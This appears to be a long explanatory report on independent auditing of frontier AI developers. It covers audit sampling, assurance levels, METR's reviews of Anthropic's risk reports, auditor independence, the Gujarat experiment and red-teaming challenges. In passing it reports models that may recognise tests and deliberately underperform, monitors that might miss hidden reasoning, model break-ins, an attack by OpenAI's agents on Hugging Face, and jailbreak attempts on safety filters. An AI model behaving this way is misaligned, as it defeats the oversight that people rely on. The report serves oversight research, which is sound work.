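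An auditor who finds no violations in a sample can still estimate how many there could be in total. If 18 of the 200 decisions had skipped approval, a random sample of 30 would have missed them all less than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 18 skipped approval, but cannot say that none did.

This assumes the auditor picks the files and the list is complete. If the company left the improper decision off the list, checking every file on it would not reveal that decision. The auditor would need a second source, such as server logs that record which models ran, or an employee who remembers the release. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers as well as random checks, and at the highest levels they would add evidence from the computing hardware.

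### From draft findings to an expired report

If the auditor finds that 2 of the 30 decisions had no approval on file, the best simple estimate is that about 13 of the 200 lacked one, though with so small a sample the true number could be much lower or higher. The auditor also has to ask whether these were mistakes or deliberate breaches, and may need more than the files to find out.

The company then sees a draft of the report. If it produces a misfiled approval email, the auditor should correct the finding. If it argues instead that the rule was never meant for minor updates, it is disputing the standard, so a careful auditor would keep the finding and print the company's reply beside it. Brundage and colleagues want these exchanges to happen at set points and on the record, with arbitration for disputes the two sides can't resolve. Otherwise a company could wear an auditor down with many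 rounds of friendly comments.

A published audit should state its scope, its conclusion, the auditor's reservations and how much confidence the work supports. The public will often get a summary or a redacted version, while the board and perhaps a regulator see the full text. The terms on which auditors are paid and allowed to publish can weaken even a well-run audit.

An audit's conclusion also goes out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards, and lapse or drop to a lower status when one of them changes. Slow-moving matters, such as who has authority to stop a release, might need a check once or twice a year. A new training run or a serious incident would need its own review, and automated monitoring would track day-to-day changes in the service the public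 uses. Auditors and companies have not yet agreed how big a change should trigger a new review. At the imaginary company, a year-old finding about approvals would be of little use if the head of the safety team had since left and the company had rewritten its release process.

### How much confidence an audit can give

The paper grades audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At the lowest level, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, while at the highest the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat. The dates in the table are the paper's estimates from January 2026.

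| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | Already |
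| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; serious misstatements | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
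| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

The estimates for the top two levels depended on large investments starting soon. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It puts the cost of an audit at very roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

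On this scale, an AAL-1 auditor could report that it found no sign, in three weeks of testing, that a model helps with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could say that the company followed its release rule for a particular model. Neither could rule out a second model that the company had kept secret. The level describes how confident the auditor is in its findings, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards were very poor.

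### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and its access has grown unevenly. Anthropic wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), partly as practice for future obligations, and released it with both an internal review and METR's. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, which they defined as models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

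For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the drafts with and without redactions, followed up on the arguments and obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It agreed that the risk was low and thought the redactions were justified. But it thought Anthropic had relied too much on its claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR doubted that this held for simple thoughts, such as noticing that it is being tested, and thought Anthropic might be too confident in its monitoring. METR also acknowledged that its own methods would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review.

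Both Anthropic's report and the review went through several revisions before publication, which probably improved them but makes it harder for readers to tell what the reviewer first found. METR later dealt with this by publishing two versions of its reviews. In March 2026 it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 as it stood on 11 February, reviewed it again after Anthropic sent a new version on 3 March, and listed the differences between the two reviews in an appendix.

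METR gave its most critical verdict in May 2026, when it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. The survey had too few respondents, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to judge such things accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

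METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields since its release. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. An auditor has to judge the argument as well as the conclusion, because a company that reaches the right conclusion by weak reasoning may get the next one wrong.

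Anthropic responded by proposing changes to the report. METR expected the public version to follow them and wrote its second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on that basis, but still found the conclusion inadequately supported. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, list a new threshold for the automation of AI research and changes to the rules on redaction and review. These overlap with METR's concerns, although Anthropic may have had other reasons for them.

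The clearest change was that Anthropic gave METR far more material on automated research for the August report, including internal test scores, data on how it trains its models, and interviews with the people who build them. The work took 11 weeks, as Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The review resembles AAL-2 in duration and access, though it addressed one question rather than the whole company.

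Anthropic had said that its models had not yet reached its threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

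METR drew on a companion study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

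The study also shows why METR had distrusted the February survey. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Individual productivity differs from a company's overall progress, but anyone who had only the polls might have expected far more than a doubling. This time METR could compare what people said with the test scores.

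Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where they have to take METR's word, but not whether they would have reached the same conclusion. The review of the July models also dated quickly, because Anthropic had finished training two more models by the time it was published.

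METR's other review of the August report was much lighter. It covered misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had begun before the October agreement on access, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. Because this kind of review relies on the company's own document, it can find flaws in the argument but can't uncover evidence the company left out.

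That limitation matters because companies can overlook evidence without meaning to. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that a search of about 141,000 records of model behaviour had found three break-ins by its models. In August, before METR had examined anything, gathering records for METR's inquiry led Anthropic to a set that the search had missed, where it found a fourth break-in. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

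### Auditing conduct when nobody can measure the risk

Nobody has an agreed way of measuring how dangerous an AI model is, as accountants do for counting money, so critics of auditing can fairly ask what an auditor is supposed to check. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many standard tests are of poor quality, that models may have seen the questions in training, and that it is often unclear what a score measures. Some of Anthropic's best tests of research ability no longer help much, because its models score close to the maximum.

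The models may also behave differently when tested. Anthropic warned in its August report that they may recognise tests more often than researchers think and could deliberately do badly on them, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. More realistic tests would help, but researchers cannot reliably tell how often a model recognises that it is being tested.

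These are serious problems for any auditor who wants to certify that a model is safe. METR had 11 weeks of unusually good access, but its staff and Anthropic's were still very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence. An auditor's approval could make matters worse if the public took it as a guarantee. Financial auditors have long faced this misunderstanding, since many people believe a clean audit rules out fraud.

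But an auditor can check a company's conduct even when nobody can measure the risk. An auditor can establish whether the imaginary company approved its releases without knowing how dangerous the models were. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" without needing a theory of catastrophe. Auditors can also test safeguards directly. According to METR's list of its work, a METR employee spent three weeks in spring 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. These were worth fixing regardless of how likely an agent was to exploit them.

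A company could follow every step of a poor procedure and still be unsafe, and an auditor who checked only the steps would give it a clean report. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become box-ticking exercises, so they want auditors to judge whether the tests were adequate as well as whether the company ran them. Judging adequacy brings back some of the scientific uncertainty, though it is easier to tell that a test was too weak to support a conclusion than to tell what the true risk is.

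METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether the July models had crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and better measurements may never fully settle the question. But Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its AI development more closely by the time it reaches that threshold, and an auditor could check today how many of those protections are in place.

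## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and who controls what is published

An auditor who finds that a company lacks a promised protection has to decide how bluntly to report it. That decision is harder if the company chose the auditor, pays the fee and can block the report. Companies in most industries hire their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no audit market that worked any other way.

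### How an auditor comes to favour the client

The most obvious pressure on an auditor is the hope of repeat work. Suppose an auditor expects to keep a client for five more years at a profit of $500,000 a year, or $2.5 million in total. If a critical report makes the client 40 percentage points more likely to leave, publishing it costs the auditor about $1 million on average (0.4 × $2.5 million). This pressure exists even if nobody offers a bribe and the client never mentions future work.

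An auditor has more to lose by challenging a client that also buys other services from it. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned about $25 million in 2000 from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from consulting and other work for it. The combined $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners in Houston who handled the account depended on it far more. Several of Enron's finance executives had come from Andersen. When an Andersen partner objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took the partner off the work. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of hiding debts and inflating profits, and the scandal destroyed Andersen too.

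Credit rating agencies have a similar problem, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, that rated the same companies. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. The researchers also cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try.

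AI evaluators depend on access as well as fees. Nobody can examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees, so an evaluator who upsets one developer may lose access to some of the most important systems. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters in October 2026 that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

After METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, the published report left out nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR had this worry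 even though it takes no money from AI companies.

Government evaluators can lose access too. Anthropic reportedly withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model (ITPro, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, 2026).

### The experiment in Gujarat

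The best evidence on how to change auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. An auditor visits three times a year, takes readings and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors.

The written rules were strict. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports. However, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. At most plants, this was less than it cost to take the readings properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

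Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
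- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

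| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed a plant within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors understated pollution on average, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the drop was not due to better auditors.

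About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

How the regulator responded to violations probably explains this pattern. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its electricity more than 70% of the time. When a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, the regulator made these threats less than 10% of the time. The owner of a slightly dirty plant therefore had little to fear from an honest audit.

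The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the change in the auditors' honesty. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of breaking the limits. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, put its benefits at $7,300. They also warn that over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

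### What carries over to AI companies

The old audit system in Gujarat suggests that professional standards may not be enough to keep AI auditors honest. It had qualification requirements, rotation and the threat of disqualification, but plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and more than a quarter of the readings gave false assurance.

The experiment gives less support to any single remedy, because the researchers tested the four changes as a package and could not separate their effects, except for some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the parts depended on one another. For example, a central fund would do little good if companies could still choose their auditors, nor would random assignment if the fee didn't cover the work. An AI industry that set up a shared fund and changed nothing else could not expect the same results.

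Repeat checks would also be harder for AI audits. An engineer in Gujarat could return to the same outlet and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. A second AI auditor could recheck some findings in the same way, such as whether the safety team approved a release or how a stored version of a model scored on a fixed test. But METR's view that Anthropic's models may have crossed a threshold for automating research is a judgement about conflicting evidence, so a second team's disagreement would not show that METR was biased or careless.

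Gujarat also had far more plants and auditors than AI has companies and evaluators. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. If there were three qualified evaluators, a company could try to stay on good terms with all of them, and a random draw would achieve little. AI companies take much longer to understand than textile factories. METR needed 11 weeks for one question about Anthropic. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where an auditor has a lot to learn about a client, assignments should last longer than a year.

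Auditors in a market with few firms may have more reason to protect their reputations. METR, for example, could lose the public's trust if it approved a claim that later proved false. But a few firms also dominate the American credit rating market, and their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis were notoriously poor.

The largest difference between the Gujarat plants and AI companies is the regulator. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off utilities at least once at about 10% of the plants, so the owners had good reason to care what an auditor reported. The White House accord carries no penalties. More honest audits of AI companies would inform the public, but the Gujarat experiment gives little reason to think they would change a company's conduct unless somebody was prepared to act on them.

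### What each remedy would cost

Central assignment most directly removes the threat of losing repeat work. The imaginary auditor who stood to lose $1 million by publishing a critical report would lose nothing if the client had no say in the next appointment. A much smaller penalty would then be enough to keep the auditor honest. Without central assignment, if checkers re-examined one audit in five and caught every whitewash, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million to outweigh the $1 million loss (0.2 × $5 million = $1 million).

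The drawback is that somebody has to make the assignments and keep the companies from influencing them. A company would also have to show its most valuable secrets to people it hadn't chosen, and might share as little as possible. The assigning body could reduce this problem by letting companies object to an evaluator for stated reasons, such as a recent job with a rival, but a company that objected too many times would in effect be choosing its own evaluator.

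A pooled fund would keep an auditor's income from depending on any one client. The sums need not be large. Brundage and colleagues put a moderate-assurance audit at $1 million or more, so a fund could audit all six signatories once for $6 million or more. But if contributions were voluntary, a company could stop paying after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent this, though it would probably require a law. The fund's managers would also need protection from the companies paying into it.

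Cooling-off periods are meant to stop auditors from favouring a client in the hope of a job there. After Enron, American law made members of an audit team wait a year before taking a senior finance post at the company they had audited. A similar rule for AI would do harm because few people can do the work and AI companies employ many of them. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (2024). She says she was one of its most openly critical employees and left in 2022 partly because the field needed a neutral evaluator. Barring auditors from going back to developers would do less harm than a strict rule against hiring from developers, which would have excluded Barnes and her knowledge of how they work.

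A separate body can also oversee the auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of American public companies under a nonprofit board that decides who may do the work, investigates them and sets fines. Congress did not make companies change their audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had recommended it. No such board exists for AI auditors. If one did, its inspectors would need to see some of the same secrets as the auditors, which would increase the risk of leaks, and they would come from the same small pool of experts. Oversight is still needed, because evaluators make mistakes as well as developers. ITPro reports that the testing firm Irregular was the source of the misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some proposals would have governments license and supervise AI verifiers.

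Philanthropy can pay for evaluators without waiting for a law or an agreement among companies. In August 2026 METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is more than ten times the cost of one round of moderate-assurance audits of the six signatories. But donors can lose interest or have their own views about AI. The company also still chooses its evaluator and can refuse a donor-funded one.

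### Accenture and the open letter

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards and check whether the models pursued aims their developers did not intend.

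Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but wants governments or a pooled fund to pay in the long term. Accenture may work for other developers too.

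Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but this is not an audit fee. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for evaluation, while Accenture describes it more loosely as investment in AI safety. Either description could cover much work that an outsider would not recognise as auditing.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026) quotes three minimum conditions. An evaluator should not:

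- be owned or governed by a frontier AI company;
- have other significant commercial business with one;
- accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

According to Reuters, the letter also calls for evaluators to control their own findings, for broad access and for protection from retaliation. Reuters counted more than 200 signatures by October.

Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic created the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to sell and support Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

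Accenture's size offers some protection. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Andersen's size did not protect it from Enron's influence, and the people at Faculty who evaluate Claude may depend on the contract much more than Accenture as a whole. Infobae reports that Anthropic later listed four things an evaluator needs: financial and operational independence from the company, expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

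### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication and, as of 5 October, were still asking for strict editorial control. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by 8 October.

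The companies feared that evaluators would pass their secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would weaken an audit. Employees may speak less freely when a colleague is observing, and an evaluator who has worked at only one company can't tell whether its practices are unusually careless.

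Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

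These answers do not contradict much of what Reuters reported. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval over some evaluators' reports. OpenAI's position depends on what counts as confidential, and Reuters saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. For example, the amount of computing power used to train a model is a trade secret, but it may also be evidence of how dangerous the model is.

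The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the risk without giving up control of their reports. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. According to Clubic, the METR team at Anthropic keeps its work secret even from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company.

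On 15 October Anthropic agreed to terms with METR that were much closer to Amodei's promise. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. The agreement excludes the architecture of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic says it will generally try to share that too when the need is great enough.

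According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR worked on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. The document says nobody should regard this work as an audit. For its Frontier Risk Report in 2026, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, and the companies could then approve the non-public evidence METR wanted to use.

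Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and the others have fewer rights than METR. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Infobae reports that METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in October, so Accenture was not yet in it, although it had been promised access comparable to an employee's.

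### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz collected the terms from OpenAI's and the assessors' announcements. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study how models work internally during training.

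| Arrangement | Scope | Length | Access | Payer | Redaction rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Models, alignment and safeguards | Open; investment planned over five years | Promised as comparable to an employee's; details unsettled in September | Anthropic | Terms unclear; Anthropic approves new evaluators' reports at first |
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No fixed term reported | Six people with laptops, offices and internal tools, but no customer data, privileged material or architecture | METR's donors | No veto; redactions in narrow categories, on which METR may comment |
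| OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims about subversion | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints (saved versions from training), training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Unclear | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Unclear | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run | METR's donors | OpenAI redacts confidential information; METR may disclose major redactions |
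| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, tests, results, safety documents and researchers | Unclear | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Unclear | Model internals | Unclear | Unclear; Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

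Under Apollo's terms, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff told Apollo, Apollo may be unable to publish it, but can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but an employee's warning that was never written down could still be left out of the report.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The pilots are short, assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called METR's assignment extremely narrow. OpenAI noted that the assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

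The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week there. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised the same kind of access as an employee, and nobody had a good answer. The three are in dispute with OpenAI and have reason to judge it harshly, but the published terms support their central point.

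OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and says they meet its commitments under the White House accord. They may well do so, because the accord asks for much less than Altman promised. The projects also fit the narrower idea of outside assessment that the company set out a year earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). That paper describes evaluations of frontier models that confirm claims about their capabilities and safeguards, or add evidence about them. An assessor could carry out these evaluations without checking whether managers had followed the company's safety rules.

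### Doubts about METR's own independence

METR has agreements with both companies, so its independence matters. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned that independence because of METR's connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times.

The reply addresses only part of the criticism. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but its published rule does not mention investors. It lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funding, and the fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR also uses significant amounts of free computing credit from the companies it evaluates. It discloses these credits, and says that if it can't remove a conflict of interest,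 it will disclose it in the relevant assessment.

METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its list of donors. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have challenged its claims about automated research in both May and November 2026. METR could still have a subtler bias, since its staff share many assumptions with safety researchers at the companies and could overlook the same problems. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would help. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but also warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

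### How much assurance the arrangements can give

An auditor's independence is separate from its access, and the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) mainly reflect how much an auditor can see and check. Of the six arrangements, METR's with Anthropic is the strongest on both. METR's access to internal tools and staff is enough for AAL-2, the moderate level, and exceeds it in places. The arrangement falls short of AAL-3, which requires white-box access and authority to examine anything, because Anthropic can still withhold whole categories of information.

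The team's small size is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026). Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of procedure. Six people could reach moderate assurance about the questions they choose to examine, but not about everything Anthropic does.

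Apollo's four months of work and its access to training data and monitoring records could support AAL-2 for its four claims, though not for OpenAI as a company. METR's work at OpenAI might reach a similar level for one training run if it lasts long enough. Transluce's six weeks fit AAL-1, the limited level. Goodfire's project is closer to technical consulting than to an audit, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, but Goodfire reportedly turned it down.

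If OpenAI removes the evidence behind a conclusion, the public has less reason to trust that conclusion than the assessor who saw the evidence does.

Accenture's work is the hardest to rate. Employee-level access could eventually support AAL-2, but the terms published so far don't justify a rating above AAL-1. Anthropic could resolve some of the doubt by publishing the contract, including the fee, the grounds on which it can end the work, and the date its right to approve Accenture's reports expires.

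## Outside researchers: red teaming, bounties and legal protection

Six METR researchers can look inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it, but anyone with an account can test its products. Outside researchers who test products this way see much less than an auditor, since they can't read test logs or question staff, and they mostly study models that are already on sale. But the company did not pick them, and there are many of them, with a wider range of skills and languages than any one firm has.

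Having many testers helps most with rare flaws. Suppose each tester has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they succeed or fail independently, six testers would have about a 6% chance of finding it between them, and 300 would have about a 95% chance. But testers who all learned the same methods may all miss the same flaw. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* warns that red teams with too similar an approach can create a false sense of security.

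People whom the company did not choose can also study things it would rather leave alone. The artist Reid Southen examined whether the image generator Midjourney copied existing pictures, and reported a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation, according to Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Southen is one of the co-authors.)

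### What makes a red-team exercise evidence

A company could truthfully announce that it had red-teamed a model (attacked it to look for flaws) after two employees spent a day on it. To judge the result, an outsider needs to know who took part, how long they had, what access they had, what they found and what the company then fixed.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives most of this information for two tests of filters that block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single way to bypass the safeguards and make the model answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered a reward of up to $15,000, but nobody found a universal jailbreak.

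This is a good result, but it has limits. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 1,000 hours, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The test is therefore good evidence against a rate higher than one per 1,000 hours, but a well-funded group could easily spend 1,000 hours searching. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

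Anthropic reworked the filters to refuse less, then invited the public to attack a protected version of Claude for a week in February 2025.

| What an outsider needs to know | Anthropic's public challenge |
|---|---|
| Who took part | 339 people |
| Time | About 3,700 hours in total |
| Access | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the filters, and software that marked each answer |
| Findings | Four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
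| Fixes | Anthropic promised to use the findings in later versions but listed no specific repairs |

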